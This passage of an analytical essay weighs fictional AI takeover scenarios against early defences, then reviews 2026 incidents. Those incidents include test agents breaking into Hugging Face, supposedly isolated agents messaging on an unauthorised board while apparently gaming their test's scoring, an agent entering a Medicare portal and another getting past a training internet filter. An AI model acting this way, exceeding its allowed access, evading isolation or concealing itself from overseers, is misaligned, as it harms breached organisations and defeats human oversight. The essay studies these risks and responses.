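They also disagreed about how far behind a loyal AI could be and still help. Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap was probably too large, because the leading AI could sabotage the other's preparations or think of an attack it had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expected aligning an AI to take longer than that. Davidson thought six months mattered less because an AI needs years to build physical infrastructure and take over. His point is stronger if the AI has to wait for a robot economy,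 as it does in AI 2027. A company six months behind could still install millions of filters before the attack, if captured officials allowed it.

Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, and that there would be more time to prepare if superintelligence arrived later. He then challenged Buterin to write his own scenario. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to work out who would build the protective tools, since the technology might not exist until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI could already be undermining anyone who tried to build them.

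In the same discussion, Yudkowsky raised a present-day objection by asking where he could find an AI that talks people out of the delusions other chatbots have encouraged, and why nobody had built it in advance. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI capable of securing the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself. Buterin answered this kind of argument by saying that if millions of superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence is probably less powerful than its critics fear. But that inference holds only if at least some of the copies try to make the code secure.

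Most of these objections don't apply to simple defences that people install early. An ultraviolet lamp bought in 2026 doesn't depend on Agent-5's honesty in 2028. Such defences would disrupt Clymer's scenario the most, because U3 has few robots and needs the pandemic to destroy the armies that could bomb its bases. They might also reveal Sable's virus before it had infected most of the world. In AI 2027 they would probably only postpone the attack, since the AI already controls the governments and can look for another weapon. They would make no difference to gradual disempowerment.

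### The delays in 2026

Real misbehaviour by AI agents in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly people notice and respond. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and moved to contain them. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

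Other cases took longer. In June, an agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. The access came to light in August and was reported to the government in September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Detection and reporting have thus taken from about a week to about three months. In AI 2027, people have at least 15 months, while Sable needs only days to escape.

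The companies reacted quickly once they knew. In "Path to Astra", published in September, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Six days later it began to release its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

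President Trump said on 26 September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press and CBS News. The same day, he signed an accord with six technology companies that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might speed up detection but commits neither country to slowing down. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

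In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders tell the President not to stop because America is winning. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but the President refused to slow down. A company can pause its own work within days, as OpenAI did, but it can't make its competitors pause. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. A company that stops alone may soon face the same pressure to restart that OpenBrain's committee faces in the story.

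These cases are weak evidence about a concealed and far more capable system. The agents in the July attack weren't following a long-term plan to stay hidden. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. They also left a victim who could raise the alarm, whereas Agent-5's victims regard it as their best adviser. Incidents that nobody has discovered don't appear in the record, so the average known delay is probably shorter than the true average.

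The decisions were also easier. OpenAI could stop its own training runs without asking a foreign government, and the pauses delayed its work and cost it money. In the AI 2027 scenario, officials in 2028 would have to switch off the system that advises them, designs their weapons and manages their economy. A more frightening incident might make them act faster, but a capable AI would try to prevent one until their response no longer mattered.
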